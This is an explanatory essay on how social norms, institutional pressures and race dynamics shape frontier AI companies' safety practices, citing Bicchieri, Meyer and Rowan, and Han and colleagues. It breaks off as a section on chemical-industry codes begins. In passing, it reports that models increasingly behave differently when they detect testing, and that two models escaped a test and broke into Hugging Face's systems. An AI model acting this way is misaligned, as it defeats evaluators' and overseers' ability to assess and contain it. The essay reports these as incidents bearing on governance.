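# Responsible technology as a social norm: how shared expectations shape AI companies' safety behaviour

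## What is a social norm among companies, and which exist in AI safety?

Responsible technology is the idea that people who build powerful tools should look for the harm those tools might do, reduce it, and tell others what they found. In artificial intelligence (AI), this idea has become a few established practices, which companies adopted when no law required them. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities before release and publish reports on the results. Many have also set out in advance what they will do if a model proves too dangerous.

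These practices may be social norms, which a company follows because it believes that its rivals do and that people whose opinion matters think it should. But the founders may simply think testing is right, customers may pay more for a product that someone has checked, or the company's lawyers may expect a new law. While every company complies, an outsider can't tell these explanations apart. They imply different responses when a rival stops, so the word "norm" needs a fairly exact meaning.

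### Bicchieri's definition

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposes explaining people's behaviour by looking at what they expect of each other. She imagines a country where bribery is widespread and tolerated, even though it is illegal and many people sincerely condemn corruption. Knowing that someone there condemns bribes would not tell you whether they will pay one.

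Her formal definition comes in the book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. Take a rule R (say, "publish a safety report with every new model"), a type of situation S (releasing a model) and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to follow R on two conditions:

- Empirical expectation: they believe that enough others in P actually follow R in situations like S.
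- Normative expectation: they believe that enough others in P think they ought to follow R. Some people also need to believe that those others may punish a breach or reward compliance.

The preference is conditional. If someone came to believe that others had stopped following the rule, or no longer cared whether anyone did, they would no longer want to follow it. A norm can therefore exist even when no one is following it, since people may be ready to comply once others do. People also differ in how many others they consider "enough", so the same news can lead one person to stop complying while another continues.

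The definition rules out several things that look like norms. A habit doesn't depend on what others do. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whatever her neighbours do, and a software company backs up its code whether or not other companies do. A moral belief, at least in its pure form, doesn't depend on others either. An engineer who thinks it wrong to hide a dangerous test result will object even where everyone hides them. Laws are backed by formal penalties, while the sanctions behind a social norm (the costs that others impose on someone who breaks it) are informal, from gossip to ostracism, and sometimes there are none. In business, self-interest is the hardest to distinguish from a norm. If a large customer refuses to buy a model without a safety report, the company writes the report to get the sale, regardless of what its rivals do.

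Social norms also differ from conventions such as driving on the right, which nobody is tempted to break once everyone else follows them. Following a social norm means giving something up. Bicchieri applies the term to what game theorists call mixed-motive games, where interests conflict but everybody could gain from cooperating.

Bicchieri's standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about these payoffs will defect whatever the other does, because 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than 0. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. That player's best choice is to do whatever the other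 does. The norm therefore turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Bicchieri argues that when the expectation of cooperation fails, people revert to the original game and behave "selfishly".

### One company's decision

Suppose five frontier AI companies are each about to release a model and must decide whether to publish a system card, a report on how the company tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Writing the card takes staff time and may delay the launch, and publishing it shows critics and competitors the model's weaknesses. Much of the benefit is somewhat greater public trust in AI, which all five companies share, including any that publish nothing. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues,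 2025) makes the related, more general point that one company's decision to hold back a system doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes if another company releases one instead. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google, which has an interest in that argument, but the argument is correct, though limited.

At first, all five companies publish system cards. Company A's executives see that their four rivals publish, and they believe that researchers, officials and those rivals would think badly of A if it didn't. Because of both expectations, A publishes, although it would stop to save money if none of the others published.

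Then D and E release models without a system card, so A sees only two of its four rivals publishing. Each company needs to see a certain number of others publishing before it treats the rule as still in force. Suppose A needs three, B needs two and C needs none. A stops publishing, which leaves B with only C, so B stops too and C continues alone. Four companies have now stopped, though neither A nor B has changed its mind about whether system cards are a good thing. C was never following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because it published out of conviction or for a commercial reason of its own. While all five companies were publishing, an outsider could not have told that C differed from A.

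The slide isn't inevitable, and the thresholds are invented for illustration. If D and E are heavily criticised, A's executives may conclude that the rule still holds and that the two companies will soon follow it again. If the penalty is heavy enough, A will publish out of self-interest, however many rivals do. But without some reaction, two companies can be enough to start the slide in an industry this small, because they can make up half of each remaining company's rivals.

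Applying the definition to companies stretches it. Bicchieri writes about people, and a company has no beliefs of its own, so the relevant expectations are those of the executives who make the decision. Her formula also assumes that the same population complies with the norm and expects compliance. In AI, rival companies are the ones that comply or fail to, but much of the pressure comes from researchers, employees, investors and officials, who have no model to release. All of them form the company's reference group, the people and firms whose conduct and opinion matter to it. Rivals can therefore lose faith in the norm while everyone else's expectations remain as strong as before, which is a messier situation than the one Bicchieri models.

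Bicchieri's remarks on hidden conduct carry over more easily. When others cannot observe whether someone complies, people can support a rule publicly while often breaking it in private. She suggests that such norms may last longer for this reason, and may then collapse quickly once people learn how common the violations are. Anyone can check whether a system card exists, but very few people outside a company can check how hard its staff looked for problems before writing it.

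### The practices companies now expect of each other

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of what AI developers do about risk. It drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. Five of the practices it describes stand out as ones that a frontier AI company now has to either follow or justify not following.

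A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It consists mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will tighten security around the model and restrict how people can use it. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

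Companies test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Some tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that show whether a model can do things like help with a cyberattack. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A known weakness of both is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

The system card, or model card, reports the results of those tests along with basic facts about the model's training and limits.

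Outside testing means people who don't work for the company, such as independent evaluators or government institute staff, examine the model themselves. They often get less access than company staff, but they can find things the company missed.

Whistleblower protection is a promise or legal rule that employees who report a danger will not be punished for it. It matters because much AI development happens out of public view.

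These five are not equally well established. Bengio and colleagues call publishing test results in a system card common practice. They describe outside checks on whether companies keep to their own frameworks as limited so far, partly because there are no standardised external audits. Companies can also meet the expectation of having a safety framework while choosing fairly freely what it commits them to, so the twelve frameworks reflect less agreement than their number suggests. Under OpenAI's framework, further development stops when a model reaches the "Critical" level without specified safeguards. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model at its "High" level and stops development at "Critical". At Nvidia, the highest risk score leads to a detailed assessment that an independent committee has to approve, and xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks.

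The frameworks do have some influence on what companies do. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. They followed their own rules even though doing so placed some burden on them. This is consistent with a social norm, but it is equally consistent with conviction, and with fear of the consequences if a released model helped someone build a weapon.

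### How the list formed, 2017 to 2024

AI companies adopted the vocabulary of responsibility before the practices. In *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, Tollon and Vallor (2025) trace the label "Responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began using it for research on making their products fairer, safer and more transparent. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, PwC and Accenture then produced statements of principles. Critics soon complained of "ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate their care for the environment. Tollon and Vallor argue that the complaint had force because a company could define responsibility as narrowly as it liked. In Bicchieri's terms, there was hardly a rule R to follow. A value such as fairness doesn't tell a company what to do on the day of a release, so its rivals can't see whether it complied.

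In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, saying that people might misuse the full one. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. OpenAI said in its announcement that it wanted a wider discussion of publication norms in AI research. Many researchers thought the company was being too cautious, and some accused it of seeking publicity. As an attempt to start a norm, the episode had a visible rule but no empirical expectation behind it, since nobody else was yet doing the same. Staged release did spread later, and Bengio and colleagues now list it among the ordinary ways of limiting risk.

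In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The commitments included having people inside and outside the company test models before release, and reporting publicly on what the models could and could not do. They already covered most of the safety practices expected of AI companies today. The companies have kept these promises unevenly, but from then on each knew what the other six had promised and that the US government knew it too.

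Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy borrowed the idea of graded levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required Anthropic to meet stricter security and deployment standards as a model's abilities reached a higher level, and to pause if it could not meet them in time. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but the first version gave other companies a pattern for turning a general worry into thresholds and the actions to take when a model reaches them.

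Governments then helped spread the pattern. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep a risk below the company's own threshold.

Governments helped bring about both sets of promises. The White House convened the companies that made one set, and the British and South Korean governments hosted the summit that produced the other. A company may have signed because it expected its rivals to comply, which fits Bicchieri's account, or it may have hoped that a visible promise would make legislation seem less urgent. We can't tell which from the signature alone.

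### How some of the practices became law

If companies hoped to avoid legislation, they did not succeed in Europe. The main law there is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024 and sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. The Act states those duties broadly, and a code of practice gives the details. The EU published the code in July 2025, and companies may choose whether to sign it. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models and covers the familiar topics of evaluations, risk assessment, information security, and reports of serious incidents.

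The EU code of practice is an unusual kind of law because companies don't have to sign it, but those that do can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act. When the first companies signed in August 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta declined. The US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

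Parts of the code cover how a company manages risk internally. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a signatory's safety framework must describe who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the system works. The company must give those people adequate money, staff, information and computing power. It must also promote "a healthy risk culture", which comes close to a legal duty to have the right norms.

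The Commission could not punish anyone for neglecting the duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, and that it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models have to address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, as well as threats to fundamental rights. A later amending package, the AI Omnibus, postponed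 the Act's rules for certain high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or later, but the rules for general-purpose models went ahead on time.

*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) described Brussels as now the world's top AI regulator, which is fair on paper, but the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 also have another year of grace, because the timetable reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gave new models one year and existing models two. In July 2026, just before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who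 had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Europe was then still relying on a norm that companies disclose such incidents voluntarily.

California took a more direct route. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was turning his Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) into a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law is less strict about outside testing, since a developer must disclose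 how far third parties took part in assessing a model but does not have to invite them.

Critics think the state accepted too weak a law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped provisions on safety and liability. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed which employees qualify for protection. The final text covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not be protected.

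The law still stands a year after it passed, and other states have copied its approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, counts three states with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. By mid-September 2026, Newsom had also signed new California bills on chatbots and on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The main threat to these state laws is federal. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, which has not been formally introduced. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

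Even where nobody contests SB 53, California still has much to decide. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the choices the state still has to make well: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. The report explains that the law relies on companies to work out suitable practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check. Some of the report's contributors and advisers have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant to its recommendation to trust companies, though it recommends verification just as firmly.

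In the example of the five companies, D and E can no longer quietly drop their reports under SB 53, so A and B have less reason to expect them to. The law has much less effect on what the reports contain. A company still chooses its own thresholds and tests, and decides how cautious to be when the results are ambiguous, within limits that California has barely begun to set. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) calls voluntary commitments the actual operative form of governance for the most capable AI systems. That description remains largely true of the content of frameworks and system cards, but it is out of date in Europe and California on whether companies have to publish them.

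### Where the norms do not reach

This description fits companies in some countries much better than in others. Bengio and colleagues tabulate the 12 safety frameworks that signatories of the Seoul commitments had released. Nine come from American companies, and the others from Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. None comes from a company in China or the European Union, although Zhipu AI of Beijing and Mistral AI of Paris had both signed the commitments.

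The law has since brought European companies closer to the norm. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the code of practice, including Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. A signatory whose model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk must have a safety framework, regardless of peer pressure. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta has published its own framework but has not signed the code, so it accepts the practice while refusing the European version of the obligation.

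No major Chinese developer is on the list either. However, 17 Chinese companies signed safety pledges that the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated in December 2024 and updated in 2025, and China has a non-binding national AI Safety Governance Framework. Chinese companies therefore recognise some expectations about safety, but by early 2026 they had not adopted the practice at the centre of the Western list, a published framework with thresholds and stated consequences. The EU's AI Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU.

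Bicchieri's definition allows for this, because a rule can be a social norm in one population and not in another. But AI companies do not agree on who belongs to the population. An executive in San Francisco who compares the company with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sees a rule that nearly everyone follows. An executive who also counts DeepSeek and Alibaba as competitors has a ready argument for relaxing the rule, because some of the strongest rivals have never adopted it.

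## Why would a company follow an expectation that costs it money?

An executive who wants to relax a safety rule because DeepSeek never adopted it is right that the rule can cost the company money, since a rival that skips the tests can reach customers sooner. Sociologists who study organisations have long explained why companies accept such costs, starting with how outsiders see the company. Game theorists start with the rival instead, and can better explain when the cost becomes too high.

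### What a company gains by looking responsible

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why formal procedures spread even though researchers who studied real organisations kept finding that people broke the rules, ignored decisions and evaluated results too vaguely to control anything. These findings conflicted with the usual theory that organisations have departments, policies and written procedures because these coordinate the work efficiently.

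Meyer and Rowan's answer was legitimacy, the general belief that an organisation's conduct is proper. People share standard ideas about what a well-run organisation should have. Adopting those elements makes it easier for an organisation to attract staff, loans and investment, whether or not those elements work. An organisation without them looks negligent, and may face higher insurance premiums, legal liability and lost support. Meyer and Rowan call these shared ideas "myths", meaning that people take them for granted without checking their effects, though the ideas can still be true.

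Safety is one of their examples. Once laws, unions and public opinion had taken up safety, companies needed safety departments and safety programmes. They also needed No Smoking signs, even where nobody enforced them, to avoid a charge of negligence. A published safety framework may protect an AI company in the same way. If one of its models causes serious harm, the company can show a court that it took the recognised precautions. Without a framework, it would have to explain why it had none.

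Meyer and Rowan expected this pull to be strongest where outsiders cannot judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to inspect what a school has taught someone, so schools depend on credentials and approved procedures. Customers can soon tell whether an AI model writes good code, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it is safe. We should therefore expect AI companies to compete on how well their models perform, but to rely on recognised procedures for safety.

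Some companies also write the procedures that others follow. Meyer and Rowan describe carmakers trying to shape the legal and popular standards for a satisfactory car, which their rivals then have to meet. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a pattern that later appeared in Californian and European rules. Whatever its motives, a company that invents a practice can recover some of the cost if everyone else has to adopt it.

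### Copying, professional standards and coercion

Legitimacy explains why a company would want a recognised safety policy, but not how a particular kind of policy came to be recognised. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field become alike. They argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main source of formal procedure, and they described three pressures that make organisations alike. *Technohybridism* (2026) defines these as imitation under uncertainty, professionalisation, and rules and dependence. Larsen (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*, used the same three pressures to discuss how AI technologies in general gain acceptance. These pressures also fit the spread of safety frameworks fairly well.

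AI companies began copying each other's safety policies early. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, nobody knew exactly which abilities made a model too dangerous to release, or how to test for them reliably. Adapting a rival's document in that situation takes less work than starting from nothing, and it is safer because a critic then has to attack both companies. OpenAI published a framework that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, both with thresholds tied to dangerous abilities. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes DiMaggio and Powell's judgement that common structures probably owe more to copying than to evidence that they make organisations more efficient. If so, the similarity among AI companies' frameworks is little evidence that the design works.

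Professional standards reach a company through the people it hires. AI safety specialists read the same papers and use many of the same tests, and when they change employers they bring a view of what a competent company does. A safety lead who ran a certain test at one company will probably want to run it at the next. This pressure could persist even if rivals change their behaviour, because it depends on what employees think their job requires.

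Coercion includes pressure from anyone an organisation depends on, as well as from the law. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. The companies that promised frameworks at Seoul had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several published theirs in the weeks just before it. This timing suggests that copying and professional conviction produced the first few frameworks, and that government pressure produced most of the rest. But government pressure may have influenced the early ones too, because the White House had obtained promises about testing before Anthropic published its framework.

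It matters which pressure influenced a company most, because each fails in a different way. A company that copied its framework from the market leader may drop it when the leader does, and one that wrote its framework to satisfy a government may lose interest when the government changes. A framework that the staff believe in is least likely to be dropped while those staff stay.

### Policies adopted for show

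Meyer and Rowan's best-known idea is decoupling, in which an organisation keeps a rule but lets daily practice differ from it. Many organisations do this because following a general rule in every case is expensive and sometimes silly, but dropping it would damage their legitimacy. Some signs of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan list are vague goals, a lack of data on results, and inspections that are only a formality. Outsiders often go along with this because accepting a document at face value is easier than checking it.

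Critics who complain of "ethics washing" say that companies decouple in the hope that looking ethical will weaken or prevent regulation. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, tested this charge against 24 companies that built AI themselves and had committed to principles for it. Of the 19 that had their own principles, all mentioned fairness, 18 mentioned transparency or explainability, and 17 mentioned security or safety.

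De Laat then searched the web for signs that the companies had acted on their principles. He found that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mainly by building software tools and releasing them for anyone to use, and concluded that the charge of mere ethics washing did not fit them. About 21 others had less to show, although a search of public material in English would miss whatever they did in private. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this combination of near-identical principles and very uneven practice. Some ten companies publicly asked for government regulation, though most wanted it confined to high-risk uses. Those requests fit less well with the charge that companies adopt principles only to prevent regulation.

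The critics can also be answered without relying on the companies' good faith. Meyer and Rowan wrote that displays of commitment are "not simply vacuous", because people who publicly support a policy also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. They also observed that an organisation without the proper procedures strengthens its "internal dissidents". A company that has the procedures on paper but ignores them may well strengthen its dissidents too.

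Suppose a company publishes a safety framework mainly to please officials. In it, the company promises not to release a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and it hires people to test for this. Shortly before a launch, the test goes badly. Because of the framework, an engineer who objects can quote the company's own promise instead of offering only a personal opinion about risk. An executive who still wants to launch must fix the problem, find a reading of the framework that allows the release, or change the framework where journalists and regulators can see.

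A promise can hold a company to an expectation only if it is specific enough to break, such as a stated threshold rather than a general principle of fairness. Employees must also be willing to insist that the company keep it, and interviews with ethics staff at technology companies suggest that insisting is hard. Even then, executives can loosen the policy, as companies have done when competition grew.

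### A race in which safety costs time

A good name is worth something to a company, but winning the market may be worth more. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a mathematical model of when competition defeats safety. Two companies race through a series of development rounds towards a large prize. The faster one takes all of it, and they share it if they tie. In the simplest version, each company either takes safety precautions throughout or skips them throughout. Two numbers decide most of what happens:

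- s is the speed of a company that skips safety, compared with one that doesn't. If s = 1.5, skipping safety makes a company 50% faster.
- p_r is the probability that skipping safety throughout ends in a disaster, in which the company loses everything it has gained.

Two safe companies racing each other split the prize, and payoffs are scaled so that each gets 1 per round. Two unsafe companies also split the prize, but they finish s times sooner and keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r, so each gets s(1 − p_r). An unsafe company racing a safe one takes the whole prize and gets 2s(1 − p_r), while the safe company gets almost nothing.

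Both companies are better off safe when 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r). Rearranged, that is p_r > 1 − 1/s.

To predict what companies end up doing, Han and colleagues assume a large population of companies that tend to copy whichever others are doing well and sometimes try something at random. Safety then spreads if safe companies earn more than unsafe ones against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Against one rival of each kind, a safe company earns a total of 1 + 0, and an unsafe one earns 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), or 3s(1 − p_r). Safety therefore spreads only when p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

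For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The payoffs at four levels of risk look like this:

| Chance of disaster | Each, if both are safe | Each, if both are unsafe | Unsafe company against a safe one | What copying leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Unsafe, and both gain |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Unsafe, and both lose |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Unsafe, and both lose |
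| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Safe |

Above 0.78, a norm would change little, because skipping safety is so dangerous that companies learn to avoid it anyway. Below 0.33, a norm of caution would make the racing companies poorer. Between the thresholds, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, the companies would all do better if they were careful, but copying successful companies leads them to be careless. In this zone, a norm could make the companies better off by changing how they behave.

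The kind of norm they would need varies within the zone. At a risk of 0.6, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma like Bicchieri's: a company that is certain its rival will be careful still earns more by cheating (1.2 against 1), so it must either value keeping the rule or fear a sanction. At 0.7, cheating a careful rival earns only 0.9, so a company that trusts its rival does best by being careful too. Expecting the rival to be careful is enough whenever the risk is above p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 in the example. Han and colleagues do not state this threshold, but it follows from their payoffs.

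These thresholds apply to a short race whose final prize is much larger than anything the companies earn along the way, so they should not be read as measurements of the AI industry. Under that assumption, neither formula includes the money spent on precautions or the chance of being caught in a given round, and only the lost time counts. In a long race, ordinary earnings matter more and careful companies usually do well. At some fairly low levels of risk, they are even more careful than their own interests require. Frontier AI has features of both. It looks like a long race because companies sell each generation of models while they build the next, but an executive who believes that a decisive prize is only a few years away will behave as if the race were short.

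The upper threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that the slightest lead wins everything. If skipping safety made a company only 5% faster, the lower threshold would fall to about 0.05, but the upper one would still be 0.68, and it never drops below two-thirds however small the gain in speed. A real company that launches two weeks late keeps most of its customers, so the model probably exaggerates how dangerous carelessness must become before companies give it up unprompted.

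However, "better for all" means better for the companies in the race. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one company's disaster hurts its rival, and the short-race thresholds stayed the same, but neither version counts harm to the public. Including it would make safety worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. Few people outside the industry would accept a 30% chance of disaster in return for a faster product, yet in the model that risk is too low to make safety worthwhile when s = 1.5.

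Adding companies makes the dilemma worse. With five companies in the race and s = 1.5, the lower threshold stays at 0.33 and the upper one rises to 0.94. With more companies, it is more likely that at least one skips safety and wins.

### Promises and penalties

Retaliation, the obvious remedy, means being careful at first and then doing whatever the rival did last. It often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it does not help in the short race, because the rival is already ahead by the time the careful company reacts.

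Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled what happens when careful companies can slow a careless rival down by also slowing themselves somewhat. In practice, a company might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate. If the penalty can stop the careless company altogether, careful conduct wins throughout the dilemma zone, even when the punisher has to stop as well. But companies also punish carelessness where the risk is low, which holds back work that would have left them all better off. Rewarding careful rivals, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff with them, avoids this problem.

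*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two companies can each offer beforehand to commit to safety. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. Either the rival or an outside institution then penalises a company that breaks its commitment, but a company that openly refuses to commit faces no penalty.

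Punishing only companies that break a promise gave better results than punishing all careless companies. At low risk, companies that refuse to commit and race ahead become the most common. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common are those that commit, keep their word and punish cheats. At higher risk, most companies are careful without any promise. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, finds that both approaches reduce carelessness in the dilemma zone, but punishing all careless companies also suppresses useful risk-taking.

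The 2021 model is less encouraging for the promises AI companies have actually made, because it has two features that those promises lack. In the model, companies that commit drop their precautions if a rival refuses to commit, so the refuser gets no head start, and companies that break their commitment are punished. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not make them conditional on rivals committing too, and nobody was responsible for punishing a breach.

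The penalties in the model are also severe. In the main example, the penalty cuts a careless company's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful rival. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive. A smaller penalty from an institution also works less well in the dilemma zone. California's fine of at most $1 million per violation would hardly slow a company competing for a market worth billions, but losing a team of senior researchers might. Han and colleagues suggest that punishment could work through a company's public reputation.

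### What a company has to believe about its rivals

The companies in these models copy what succeeds and have no beliefs about one another, so they cannot follow a norm in Bicchieri's sense. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explicitly consider what companies believe about one another. All three worked at OpenAI. In its announcement of the paper, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI warned that competition could lead AI companies to under-invest in safety.

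Let p be the probability, in one company's judgement, that its rival will develop AI responsibly. The company also has a value for each of four outcomes: a if both are responsible, b if only it is, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. It does better to be responsible when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation: the company trusts its rival (p is high), it gains a lot if both cooperate (a is high), it loses little if it is the only careful one (b is not too low), it gains little by exploiting a careful rival (c is low), and it expects to suffer if everyone is careless (d is low).

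Bicchieri's payoffs, a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, show how these conditions interact. The left side of the inequality is 3p and the right side is 3p + 1, so cooperating is the worse choice however much a company trusts its rivals. Suppose that critics and customers punish a company that cheats a careful rival, lowering c from 4 to 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whenever p is above one half. If someone also compensates the lone careful company a little, raising b from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. A sanction may therefore work by lowering the necessary trust to a level that executives actually have, even if it is too weak to make a company comply regardless of what its rivals do.

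A company can put itself at a disadvantage by being the only careful one. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a laboratory that lets hostile outsiders try to refute its safety claims. If it does so alone, it pays for the scrutiny while its competitors spend the time on hiring, fundraising and product development. The paper proposes that research venues, funders and regulators should demand such checks from everyone. For example, it suggests that funders put 5–10% of their safety research budgets into attempts to refute prominent claims.

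Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals' intentions, doing joint safety research, opening more of a company's work to scrutiny, and rewarding high standards. Openness matters most for a norm because trust builds on itself. A company that sees a rival being careful has more reason to be careful too, and its care then reassures the rival. Suspicion builds in the same way, as in the example of the five companies and their system cards.

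They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they find this implausible. The assumption gives them a worst case to analyse, since other motives will mostly push companies towards responsibility. But they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. If executives hear often enough that every rival will cheat, their estimate of p falls, and cheating starts to look prudent.

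### Where the models are too simple

Han and colleagues' results apply to a large population in which everyone who skips safety gains the same speed, whereas the AI industry has few companies and they are far from equal. A frontier AI company knows who its few close rivals are and meets them again at every release. That should help, since a company that expects to deal with the same rivals next year has a reason to keep their trust. Inequality could help or hurt. A company that is well ahead can spend another month on testing and keep its lead, but Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder between two front-runners that are close together. They also acknowledge research finding that companies that enter a market later often do better, so being first is not always worth much, and where it isn't, companies have less reason to cut corners.

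Cheating is also easier to see in the models than in reality, because every company in them is either safe or unsafe. A real company might publish its system card on time after cutting the testing from six weeks to one, and rivals who found out would have to decide whether that broke the norm. A company can also spend too little on safety by accident, because it has misjudged the risk. If rivals punish every suspicious case, they may start a spiral of distrust over a misunderstanding, but if they punish none, the norm will have little influence on what companies do. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness for this reason.

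The race models do not include investors, although investors fund the race. They might push a company to hurry because they want the prize, or to be careful because they fear a scandal. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations with recognised procedures to get loans and investment more easily. If AI investors behave like that, easier funding would offset part of the cost of caution.

Governments appear only as referees that penalise a company for breaking its promise and have no interests of their own. Real governments buy AI and worry about falling behind other countries. As Askell and colleagues point out, AI companies can move fairly easily, so a strict government risks losing them to a more lenient one. A government that is an important customer can press a company to adopt a precaution or to drop one.

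## What became of voluntary safety norms in other industries?

In Han and colleagues' race models, safety promises worked best when someone punished the companies that broke them. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, pulp mills and banks have all faced pressure to be more careful than the law required, and the penalties for ignoring it ranged from a forced shutdown to almost nothing.

### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

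In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

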